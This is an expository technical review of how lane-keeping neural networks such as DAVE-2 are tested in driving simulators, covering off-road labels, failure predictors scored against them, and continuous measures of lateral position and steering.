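# Driving-Quality Measures as Predictors of Failure in Lane-Keeping Vehicles

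## How lane-keeping models drive and how they are tested

A lane-keeping model is a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands to keep a car in its lane. Researchers test these models mainly in driving simulators, and often record only whether the car left the road during each run. That record does not distinguish a car that stays near the middle of the lane from one that weaves, touches the edge line and recovers. Driving-quality measures grade such differences with numbers computed from position, steering, speed or braking. Much of their value depends on whether weaving and close calls predict that a car will leave the road.

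Car makers build lane keeping at several levels, from a warning when the car crosses a line to steering without a driver. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco et al., 2023) cites a report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA that ranks off-road crashes first in cost, at $15 billion, and second in frequency. The models discussed here are end-to-end, which *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) contrasts with modular designs. A modular system passes data through separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end model uses one network to turn an image into a command, so a tester can check only the command and what the car then does, with no detected lane line or planned path to inspect. As of 2024, both designs were in use and neither was clearly dominant.

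### Learning to steer by imitation

NVIDIA's DAVE-2 is the usual example of a lane-keeping model, and many studies of driving quality use it. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They put three cameras behind a car's windshield and recorded video together with a human driver's steering, collecting about 72 hours by late March 2016. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not favour going straight.

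Each frame carries one label, the driver's steering command at that moment. DAVE-2 expresses it as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight gives zero (the radius is infinite), left turns are negative and right turns positive. The network has a layer that normalises the image, five convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and three fully connected layers that end in a single number. Training adjusts about 250,000 weights to shrink the mean squared error between the network's command $\hat{\theta}_j$ and the desired command $\theta_j$ over *n* frames:

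$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{\theta}_j - \theta_j)^2$$

The network learns to copy recorded commands frame by frame, without explicit training in what a lane marking is. Researchers often call this form of imitation learning behavioural cloning. Later studies use the name DAVE-2 for networks that sometimes differ in detail from the original. The version that Biagiola and colleagues trained has 2.8 million parameters, and it imitated not a person but a programmed autopilot that had access to the car's exact position.

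Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so a model trained to copy them from recordings gets few images from a car that has strayed and few examples of how to get back. To add such examples, the NVIDIA team used the side cameras and image warping to produce views from a shifted or rotated car. They labelled each view with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial in which a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. The team suspected that the network had learned to recover from being off-centre but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

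Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how an imitation learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert would meet. If its errors didn't affect later steps, it would make *T*ε mistakes on average over *T* steps. But one mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never met, which its training didn't cover, and it may err again. The expected number of mistakes can then reach *T*²ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

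This is a worst case. Growth is no worse than linear if the learner's error stays low in the situations it creates for itself and an expert could undo any one slip within a few steps. A wide, gently curving road plausibly meets the second condition, but a narrow bend may not. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to meet the first. The learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the next round of training includes those cases.

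### One cycle of a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test the model's commands move the car and so determine what it sees next. NVIDIA's original simulator for DAVE-2 worked from recorded video, and one cycle went like this:

1. The simulator sends the network a frame, adjusted to the car's current position.
2. The network returns a steering command.
3. A mathematical model of the car's motion takes that command and computes a new position and heading.
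4. The simulator warps the next recorded frame to show roughly what the camera would see from there, and the cycle starts again.

On a straight road, the correct output is 0. If the network keeps outputting 0.001 instead, the car follows a curve with a radius *r* of one kilometre. After a distance *s*, it is about *s*²/(2*r*) to the side of its line, or one metre after roughly 45 metres. At 30 miles per hour, this takes a little over three seconds. The offset grows with the square of the distance because the steering error keeps turning the car further from its correct heading, which makes it drift sideways faster.

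That assumes the network never corrects itself, but a decent one does. As the car drifts, the road shifts in the image, and a network trained on recoveries should steer back towards the middle. So the loop can damp an error as well as amplify it. A car that keeps overshooting its corrections will weave, possibly for a long time, without leaving the lane.

Bojarski and colleagues' simulator logged a virtual human intervention whenever the car drifted more than one metre from the lane centre, then reset the car to the centre. They counted each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in a 600-second test made the car 90% autonomous. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

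### Open-loop tests

An open-loop test scores the model's outputs on recorded scenes, and those outputs do not change what it sees next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call this offline testing and the closed-loop kind online testing. The input is a sequence of images, each with its correct steering angle. The result is an average prediction error, such as the mean absolute error:

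$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\theta_j - \hat{\theta}_j|$$

Such a test is quick and needs no simulator at the time of testing, but it ignores the order of the errors. A network that constantly outputs 0.001 on a straight road has the same mean absolute error and mean squared error as one whose output flips between +0.001 and −0.001 ten times a second. In a closed loop at 30 miles per hour, the constant error puts the car a metre off its line within 45 metres, while the flipping error moves it a few centimetres.

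Ul Haq and colleagues tested steering networks in both open loop and closed loop. In the closed-loop test, they counted a safety violation if the car's greatest distance from the lane centre was 1.5 metres or more. Many of these violations had not shown up as large errors in the open-loop test, which they attributed to errors accumulating over time.

Closed-loop tests can also mislead. In mid-2019, NVIDIA found that PilotNet, the system that grew out of DAVE-2, kept driving farther between failures in simulation while becoming less stable on real roads. Bojarski and colleagues traced the problem to step 4 of the cycle. Warping a recorded frame distorts anything that stands up from the ground, such as a lamppost, and the networks had learned to steer by these distortions. A simulator that draws every frame from a three-dimensional scene avoids this problem, though its images look less like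 a real road.

### Steering angle and cross-track error

Nearly every study of driving quality uses the steering angle, which *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) defines as the angle between the front of the vehicle and the direction of the steered wheels. In simulator studies, the network commonly outputs steering as a number from −1 to +1. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16 scale car called the Donkey Car and a simulated copy of it, for which −1 and +1 correspond to 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. The car's path also depends on the vehicle's dynamics, the road surface and its sideways slope, so by 2020 PilotNet had stopped outputting a steering command and instead produced a path for a separate controller to follow.

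Cross-track error, which some papers call lateral position, is the sideways distance between the car's centre and the line the car should follow. A simulator can compute it from waypoints. Stocco and colleagues placed 22 waypoints along the middle of their track and measured the distance from the car to the straight segment joining the two nearest.

Studies use different conventions for measuring a car's distance from its target line, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Stocco and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is the middle of the road and −2 and +2 are the lane borders, and they flag the car as off-road beyond 2.22. Ul Haq and colleagues use metres. The sign shows which side of the line the car is on, but a leftward offset is positive in PilotNet, whereas a leftward steering command is negative in DAVE-2. Many measures avoid this problem by using only the size of the error. The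 target line also differs. Stocco and colleagues use the middle of a two-lane road, while Biagiola and colleagues use the centre of the right-hand lane, so a car with zero error in one study would be half a lane's width from the target line in the other.

### The Udacity simulator

Several of the main experiments used a simulator that the online education company Udacity built on Unity, a video-game engine, to teach students how to clone driving behaviour. Udacity released the source code in February 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017). The program records images and steering while a person drives in training mode, and a model drives in autonomous mode.

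Researchers have used three closed tracks. Lake Track is wide with gentle bends, and Jungle Track has narrow curves and elevation changes that limit visibility. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) added the third, known in later work as Mountain Track, along with rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. They also added a detector that registers when the car touches anything other than the road and then returns the car to a safe position.

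Jahangirova and colleagues keep the car's speed between 16 and 48 km/h and limit its steering to 25 degrees either way. A fixed rule sets the throttle and slows the car when it steers harder, so the network controls only the steering. At 15 frames a second, a car at top speed travels about 90 centimetres between frames.

The car drives on a track with no other traffic. This makes failures easy to attribute, because no pedestrian or other vehicle could have caused them. It also rules out several kinds of measures. Jahangirova and colleagues had to drop every measure that involves the distance to another vehicle, as well as those for lane changes and traffic signs.

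The test setup was already modest when much of this work appeared. By mid-2020, the best version of PilotNet was steering real cars on highways with a single camera for about 500 km between human takeovers. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues still used DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, partly to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Findings from these simulator tracks concern small networks that only do lane-keeping, at town speeds.

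### What counts as misbehaviour

A wrong steering command is hard to define. Stocco and Calzana give the example of a right-angle bend, where a network might reasonably choose one angle at 60 miles per hour and half that angle at 30. The best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and even a tester who knew it would have to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. They therefore define misbehaviour at the level of the whole car, so a network misbehaves in a test scenario if its outputs cause the car to fail to meet its requirements.

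What counts as misbehaviour depends on the list of requirements. Staying on the road and avoiding collisions come first, but Stocco and Calzana also include ride comfort, which a car can violate by changing its steering angle too fast, moving unstably around the centre line or braking too hard. By their definition, a car that weaves for a whole lap can be misbehaving even if it never leaves its lane. However, they limited their experiments to collisions and departures from the road, because these failures are critical and can be defined and measured precisely in a simulator.

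That leaves it unclear whether the milder violations affect only passenger comfort or are early signs of the failures that everyone agrees on. Biagiola and colleagues use the term near-failures for tests in which the model drives worse without necessarily going off the road. They asked whether near-failures in one simulator predict how often the same model fails in another. One can also ask whether, within a single run, weaving predicts a departure early enough for someone to intervene.

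## What an off-road label records and what it misses

An off-road label reduces a whole run to one yes or no. In its simplest form, a tester picks a limit *L*, follows the cross-track error *e*(*t*) through the run and records a failure if the error ever exceeds the limit on either side:

$$\text{off-road} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t |e(t)| > L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some studies choose a value for *L* directly. Ul Haq and colleagues used 1.5 metres, while NVIDIA's simulator logged an intervention at one metre. A run that peaks at 1.2 metres therefore fails under NVIDIA's rule but passes under Ul Haq and colleagues' rule.

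In the Udacity simulator, the limit on cross-track error depends on the width of the road rather than on a preset number, because the detector that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues added reacts to contact with anything but the road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a road 5.8 metres wide can move 2.0 metres to either side before its wheels reach the edge (a little less if it is angled towards the edge).

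With the limit at 2.0 metres, a run in which the car strays at most 0.3 metres from its line gets the same label as one in which it strays up to 1.9 metres. A third run, in which it strays up to 2.1 metres, gets the opposite label, although it differs from the second by only 20 centimetres, while the first two differ by 1.6 metres. The label also doesn't record whether the car in the second run came within 10 centimetres of the limit once or on every bend, or whether it steered smoothly or jerkily.

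The label also depends on where the error happens. Suppose a model on a straight road steers slightly left, along a curve with a radius of one kilometre, for 40 metres. It then steers right by the same amount for another 40 metres, which leaves the car pointing straight ahead again. The first stretch moves the car 0.8 metres to the left, and the second adds another 0.8 metres because the car is still pointing left while it straightens out. After this 1.6-metre shift, the car stays on the 5.8-metre road with 40 centimetres to spare, but it leaves a 4.2-metre road, where it has only 1.2 metres on either side. The label therefore describes a model and a road together, which is useful for deciding whether a car may use that particular road but a poor basis for comparing two models that drove on different tracks.

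### Rare failures

Good models seldom leave an easy road, so most runs end with the same label. If a model has a probability *p* of leaving the road on each lap, and the laps are independent, it completes *n* laps without a departure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model completes 30 laps without leaving the road, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5% per lap, so it could still be leaving the road about once in ten laps. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean laps, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

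Comparisons between models are also less reliable. A model that leaves the road on 1% of laps has a 74% chance of completing 30 laps without a departure. A model that leaves the road on 4% of laps still has a 29% chance, so a tester who runs both will quite often see two clean records. And 30 laps of one track in the same weather are probably worth fewer than 30 independent trials, since the model receives nearly the same images on each lap.

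Cross-track error and steering, by contrast, can be measured at every frame of every lap, including the clean ones. This is much of the appeal of driving-quality measures, but it does not guarantee that they carry information about *p*.

Researchers who study departures usually cause them themselves. Grewal and colleagues kept only models that could drive several laps of each track in sunshine without a crash or a departure. These models all have the off-road label "no" in normal conditions, so the label can't rank them. The failures in their study come from bad weather, darkness and mutants, which are copies of a model with a fault added deliberately. Some mutants drive worse without crossing a line, so they don't add to the count of off-road failures.

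### Failure predictors scored against the label

A failure predictor runs alongside a lane-keeping model and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely, so that a person or a backup system can take over. A series of studies in the Udacity simulator built such predictors and used off-road episodes to check whether the alarms were correct. The predictors all score each camera frame for how unusual or uncertain the situation is, but they compute the score in different ways.

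SelfOracle, a failure predictor by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, uses only the camera images. It passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on sunny driving rebuilds sunny scenes well and snowy ones badly, so its rebuilding error serves as the score.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts failures from the lane-keeping model's attention maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering command. The predictor averages the maps for 20 noisy copies of each image to steady the result. One version of its score is the average change in the map from one frame to the next, on the assumption that frequent large shifts in attention indicate model uncertainty.

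Grewal and colleagues tested two ways of measuring a model's uncertainty directly. A deep ensemble consists of *N* copies of the steering network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The score for an image *x* is the variance of their commands:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{\theta}_i(x) - \bar{\theta}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the command of copy *i* and $\bar{\theta}$ is the average command. The copies should give similar commands where the training data determine the right command. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running the same image through it many times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. The team tried ensembles of 2 to 120 networks, and dropout with 2 to 128 passes per image.

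Normal, sunny driving was divided into windows, and a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, was fitted to the highest score in each window. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of that curve. At the 99.9th percentile, about one normal window in a thousand should set off an alarm. Setting the threshold requires no examples of failure, which matters because nobody can collect a representative sample of failures in advance.

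For the test, Grewal and colleagues reused the ThirdEye study's recorded laps by versions of DAVE-2. There are 21 laps in severe conditions (rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, some in combination), 30 in milder rain, fog or snow, and 20 by mutant versions in sunshine. The team counted 265 failures in these laps. The simulator marks every frame as on or off the track, and the team discarded the off-track frames. They then checked for alarms in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. A failure counts as detected if an alarm occurs in that window, and as missed otherwise. Earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 40 metres, was enough to avert a failure at that speed.

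Recall is the share of failures that a predictor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The team combined them in an *F*₃ score:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{9 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This score weights recall heavily, on the grounds that a missed failure is worse than a needless alarm. A predictor that catches every failure still scores 91% even if half its alarms are false. The table gives percentages averaged over the three groups of laps. The first three columns are also averaged over the three positions of the detection window.

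| Predictor | Precision | Recall | *F*₃ | *F*₃ at 1 s | *F*₃ at 2 s | *F*₃ at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37 | 92 | 76 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 89 | 75 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 69 | 66 | 62 |

The ensembles did best by a statistically significant margin, while dropout and SelfOracle were too close to rank. Small ensembles also ran fastest. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and far longer for ThirdEye. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team reported each method at the alarm threshold that gave it the best *F*₃ on these same laps.

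The averages don't show that the two older methods did well in different conditions. SelfOracle scored 92% in severe weather but only 57% on the mutants, while ThirdEye scored 66% and 84%. A mutant drives in sunshine, so the scenery looks familiar until the car is nearly off the road. Stocco and colleagues describe one mutant that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before the car left the road, and SelfOracle's rose only afterwards.

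The ensembles scored above 90% on the mutants, which is a little surprising because they had no access to the mutants' faults. They only evaluated images recorded while a mutant drove. They were plausibly responding to where the fault had put the car, since views from near the edge of the road, or at an angle to it, are rarer in the training data than views from the middle. If so, part of what they measured was close to cross-track error, though the study did not test this.

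### Which alarms count as false

Hits and misses come from the seconds before a departure, so false alarms have to come from somewhere else. Grewal and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about where. When describing their metrics, they say that false alarms come from nominal simulations, meaning laps in normal sunny weather. In the results, they say that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, and that this is why it is lower than the alarm threshold would suggest.

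Both statements appear almost word for word in the ThirdEye study, whose method the later study follows. In their conference slides, Stocco and colleagues show hits and misses beside a detection window, and false alarms and true negatives beside a separate nominal window. Both studies also recorded three sunny laps with the unmodified model, one for each group of failures. The statements are consistent if precision is calculated using hits from laps driven in bad weather or by mutant models, and false alarms from the sunny laps.

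Precision depends on how many failures and how much normal driving the researchers happened to collect. Suppose a predictor catches 90 of 100 failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal windows. With 200 normal windows, it raises 10 false alarms, and its precision is 90%. With 2,000, the same predictor raises 100 false alarms, and its precision falls to 47%.

More importantly, the scoring ignores alarms that neither precede a departure nor occur on a sunny lap. For example, a car in fog might drift to 1.9 metres and recover, with an alarm two seconds before the peak. The alarm is not a hit, because no departure follows, and it is not a false alarm, because the lap is not sunny. A predictor that raised no alarm would score just as well. If the car had drifted 20 centimetres further, the same alarm would have counted as a hit.

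SelfOracle's original evaluation, by contrast, would have counted the foggy near-failure against the predictor. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues divided their bad-weather runs into windows of about three seconds and labelled a window as anomalous if a crash or departure followed a few seconds later. Most of the remaining windows counted as normal, apart from the recovery period after each failure, and any alarm in a normal window counted as false. Across three driving models, the best-known version of SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures. It also raised 1,027 false alarms, in 12% of the normal windows, compared with 4.6% in sunshine. The team attributed the increase to conditions that were unusual but not bad enough to cause a failure. Some of those 1,027 alarms may have come just before a close call, but off-road labels don't show how many.

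Under either scheme, a warning of a near-failure never counts as correct. Such a warning could count if the predictor forecast cross-track error instead, because a drift to 1.9 metres would then be an event to predict.

Leaving out the uneventful parts of bad-weather laps also makes one of Grewal and colleagues' conclusions hard to support. They report "a low or zero false alarm rate in anomalous conditions", and their 50-network ensemble has 100% precision and 100% recall in severe weather at all three distances from the failure. But a device that only detected snow, fog or darkness could get the same result by sounding its alarm for the whole lap, because the alarm would be on before every departure and off in sunshine.

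The figures can't rule this out. An alarm that responds to an approaching failure should be less reliable the further ahead it has to predict, but in severe weather the ensemble's recall was no lower three seconds before a failure than one second before. In milder weather it fell from 100% to 70%, which looks more like real anticipation. The SelfOracle team raised the same doubt about its own work in 2019, warning that its predictions might have hardly got worse even six seconds ahead because the tracks were full of injected anomalies throughout.

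All three teams left milder misbehaviour to future work. The SelfOracle team suggested predicting excessive changes in steering angle. The ThirdEye team planned to extend detection to "finer-grained driving quality degradations", such as erratic driving. Two years later, Grewal and colleagues also listed erratic driving as future work.

### Moving the cut-off

A label based on steering error also needs a threshold. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that predicts PilotNet's steering error, and it counts any error above five degrees as unsafe. Under this rule, a six-degree error in a single frame is unsafe even if it barely moves the car, while a steady four-degree error is safe even if it would eventually take the car off the road.

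A researcher can test how much the choice of cut-off between success and failure matters by moving it while keeping a predictor's scores fixed. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, did this for a task related to lane keeping. They studied LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from a car's cameras, and counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. To try to detect those frames, they used monitors, some of which read the network's internal activations, known as its latent space.

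They measured skill mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the 0.5-metre cut-off, their best latent-space monitor reached 0.780. When they re-scored it, without retraining, at cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, the share of frames that counted as failures fell from 80% to 14%, but the AUROC stayed between 0.703 and 0.781. The AUROC of a simpler monitor, which measured only how unusual the activations were, stayed between 0.653 and 0.737.

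The ranking of frames stayed reasonably stable when the cut-off changed, so the monitor's apparent skill did not depend on the choice of 0.5 metres. The failure rate changed almost sixfold, even though the network was the same. The results of a study that reports only how often a system fails therefore depend more on the cut-off than those of a study that reports how well a monitor ranks the failures.

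Changing the kind of failure had a larger effect. Advani and colleagues also monitored VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, on recorded city driving. They trained a separate monitor for each of several definitions of failure, using the same internal activations. The AUROC was 0.910 for a final heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's and 0.875 for a cross-track error above one metre. It was 0.780 for touching the edge of the road where the human driver had not, which is the nearest equivalent of an off-road label, and 0.705 for passing within a metre of another road user.

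Even the highest of these scores should be read with caution, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor given only the driving command (such as a left or right turn) reached 0.795, and on strongly curved paths every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors mostly distinguished turns from straight driving, much as a failure predictor in the Udacity simulator might do well by distinguishing snow from sunshine. Cross-track errors similarly rose from 25% of frames on nearly straight paths to 53% on strongly curved ones, where the best AUROC was about 0.70.

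The audit mainly tested whether a monitor needs access to a network's internals, and it found no measurable benefit from that access. A monitor using only LaneSegNet's finished map scored 0.825, and adding the activations did not improve it. For VAD, the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path predicted road-edge contact better than the activations did, at 0.818 against 0.780. This is mildly encouraging for driving-quality measures, which also use only what an observer can record from outside. But the tests were open-loop. Advani and colleagues did not vary an off-road limit while a model controlled the car, and their result for lane maps may not carry over to that case.

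### The case for a yes-or-no label

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues studied only crashes and departures, partly because a departure is easy to define and measure in a simulator. Whether a car hit a wall is also not open to the disagreement that can arise over how much weaving is too much. Researchers can reproduce and analyse each failure as well.

An off-road label gives a tester a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a run passes or fails, without requiring the correct steering command. Other researchers had worked without that command by comparing several models' outputs on the same image, or one model's outputs before and after altering the image. Both methods reveal inconsistency, which may not matter on the road, whereas leaving the road is close to the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

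A shared label also lets researchers build on each other's data. Grewal and colleagues tested four methods on laps that others had recorded and marked for failures. But studies that share a label can still score predictions differently, which can change the results. In the ThirdEye study, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle by 85% to 57% on average *F*₃, while in Grewal and colleagues' comparison, SelfOracle won by 75% to 66%. Both studies used the same off-road flag and laps from the same collection, but Grewal and colleagues replaced a fixed window of 15 frames with one based on each recording's actual frame rate and let SelfOracle use a stricter alarm threshold.

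A measure of weaving or distance from the edge can be precise but unrelated to safety, so researchers need to check it against a yes-or-no label for whether the vehicle left the road. The label is coarse, but that is acceptable for this purpose if the test includes enough failures and the researchers state what they counted as a departure.

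## Continuous measures of position, steering and margin

Most driving-quality measures come from studies of people who were drunk, medicated, tired or distracted. Researchers wanted to grade their driving without waiting for accidents, and evaluating a lane-keeping model with no recorded departures from the road is much the same problem. *Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety* describes the best-known test, which dates from the 1980s. A volunteer drives 100 km of public highway at a constant 58 miles per hour and tries to hold a steady position in the right-hand lane. A camera on the roof tracks the car's distance from the lane marking, and an instructor sits alongside with a second brake and clutch.

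The main measure is the standard deviation of lateral position, which grows as the car weaves more. Unusually, it has a reference point outside the test. *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers calibrated it against alcohol almost 30 years earlier. They have since treated a drug-induced rise of more than 2.4 cm as clinically relevant, because a blood alcohol concentration of 0.5 g/L has a similar effect. That benchmark applies to human drivers, and an extra 2.4 cm of weaving by a neural network may have quite different causes and consequences.

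Most of the steering measures come from research on distraction, partly for practical reasons. Markkula and Engström (2006), in *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric*, point out that tracking a real car's lane position takes fairly expensive equipment, while a cheap sensor can record steering wheel movements. A simulator logs both exactly, so this advantage applies only to physical cars.

### Signals and operators

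Jahangirova and colleagues surveyed this literature to find measures that might suit self-driving cars. They searched the Scopus database for papers on driving quality or performance and kept those in computer science and engineering. One of them read all 2,270 abstracts and judged 452 papers relevant. Of these, 43 listed their metrics in the abstract, and the team read the full text of another 238 whose abstracts suggested they used metrics. In those 281 papers, they found 784 uses of 126 different metrics.

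Most of the 126 measures combine a raw signal, such as speed or steering angle, with an operator that reduces the signal to one number. Common operators are the mean, maximum and standard deviation. Others count how often a condition holds, add up the time for which it holds, or give the time remaining until an event. The most common combination was the standard deviation of lateral position, used in 90 papers, followed by mean speed, used in 52. Steering measures were less common: 19 papers used the standard deviation of steering angle, 17 used the reversal rate and 8 used an entropy measure.

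The operator changes what a measure describes. When the signal is cross-track error, the mean gives the car's typical distance from its line, the maximum gives its largest distance, and the standard deviation shows how much it weaves. *Towards Intelligent Data Analytics* uses time in condition, measured as the fraction of an interval that the car spends outside its lane. An off-road label is a similar measure, since it compares the maximum cross-track error with a limit.

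The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is unsuitable for a car's offset from the centreline. A car that drives well has a mean offset near zero, and dividing by it would produce huge numbers for the best driving. Chai, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Automated Machine Learning (AutoML) Method for Driving Distraction Detection*, used the coefficient as one of their operators when they tried to detect phone use by 28 drivers from their lane keeping. They sensibly applied it to the car's distance from each side of the road but not to its distance from the centreline.

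Jahangirova and colleagues kept 26 metrics for their own experiments and later compared them with human ratings. They dropped any metric that only one paper had used, and any that needs a target or cut-off chosen in advance, which ruled out the reversal rate. The 26 also don't include steering entropy or time to line crossing, so the results don't apply to those measures.

### Measures of position

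Suppose a simulator records *n* frames, Δ*t* seconds apart, and let $e_i$ be the cross-track error in frame *i*, positive on one side of the target line and negative on the other. The mean and maximum cross-track error, both in metres, ignore the sign:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i| \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_i |e_i|$$

The standard deviation of lateral position, also in metres, needs the sign. It measures how far the car strays from its own average position $\bar{e}$, wherever that happens to be:

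$$\text{SDLP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar{e})^2}$$

The standard deviation of lateral position ignores a constant offset, so a car that drives perfectly straight with two wheels over the line scores zero, the best possible value. This suits drug research, where a volunteer may prefer to drive a little to one side of the lane. *Effects of coffee on driving performance during prolonged simulated highway driving* uses the standard deviation as its main outcome and the mean position only as a control variable. For a lane-keeping model with a target line, a constant offset is also an error. The root mean square of $e_i$, which *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* calls lane deviation, includes both the offset and the variation around it, because its square is very nearly the squared average offset plus the squared standard deviation.

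The standard deviation of lateral position can understate weaving if the simulator logs a car's distance from the lane centre but not which side it is on. A car that swings between 0.4 metres left and 0.4 metres right would be logged at 0.4 metres at the end of every swing. Jahangirova and colleagues define lateral position as a distance, so their standard deviation would have this problem if their simulator stored it without a sign.

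Lateral speed is the change in cross-track error per second, in metres per second:

$$\dot{e}_i = \frac{e_i-e_{i-1}}{\Delta t}$$

It shows how quickly the car is moving towards or away from an edge. Differencing twice more gives lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed:

$$\text{jerk}_i = \frac{e_i-3e_{i-1}+3e_{i-2}-e_{i-3}}{\Delta t^3}$$

Passengers feel jerk as a sudden tug to one side, so it usually serves as a comfort measure. The formula above, based on cross-track error, leaves out the jerk caused by the bend itself. A car that follows a bend perfectly has zero cross-track error throughout, yet its passengers feel a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* is the bend's radius. At 30 km/h and a 50-metre radius, that is 1.4 m/s². If the car goes from straight driving to that bend in half a second, the jerk averages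 2.8 m/s³. A comfort measure should therefore use the car's actual acceleration. The cross-track formula is better for spotting abrupt corrections within the lane.

### Measures of steering

The standard deviation of steering angle has the same formula as SDLP, with the steering angle $\theta_i$, in degrees, in place of $e_i$. It measures how widely the wheels turn, whether the turning was necessary or not. Steering speed, in degrees per second, measures how fast they turn:

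$$\dot{\theta}_i = \frac{|\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}|}{\Delta t}$$

Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks*, proposed a close relative for steering networks, the mean continuity error. It is the root mean square of the change between successive predictions:

$$\text{MCE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i)^2}$$

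The measure is in degrees, not degrees per second, because its formula has no time term. It is meant to penalise sudden jumps, which an average prediction error can miss. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it also works in open-loop tests, where measures of the car's position are meaningless. A similar measure could track jitter in the heading of a planned path.

The steering reversal rate counts how many times a minute the wheel swings back the other way by at least a minimum angle, the gap. Counting reversals is harder than it sounds, and Markkula and Engström found that earlier work seldom defined it precisely. In their method:

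1. A low-pass filter removes fast noise from the steering signal.
2. The program finds every point where the filtered angle stops rising or falling.
3. It moves forward from the lowest such point so far until it reaches one that is higher by at least the gap, counts one upward reversal, and starts again from there.
4. It repeats the search on the signal turned upside down, which gives the downward reversals, and divides the total by the recording's length in minutes.

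According to Markkula's *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*, the engineering standards body SAE included this method and its code in a 2015 recommended practice. Definitions of a reversal still vary, however. The mind-wandering study counts one only when the steering angle passes through zero by two degrees or more, so it would miss corrections in the middle of a bend, where the wheel stays turned to one side.

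The size of the gap determines which steering corrections are counted in the rate. In data from two simulators and a motorway, Markkula and Engström found that drivers who kept glancing at a screen made corrections of roughly two to six degrees, while drivers doing an auditory memory task made many more tiny ones, mostly under one degree. They recommended a gap of 3 degrees for visual distraction and 0.1 degrees for mental load. Neither value applies directly to the Udacity simulator, because both refer to the steering wheel, whereas the simulator's 25-degree limit refers to the road wheels. In an ordinary car the steering wheel turns around 15 times as far as the road wheels, so a three-degree turn of the steering wheel moves the road wheels by only about 0.2 degrees.

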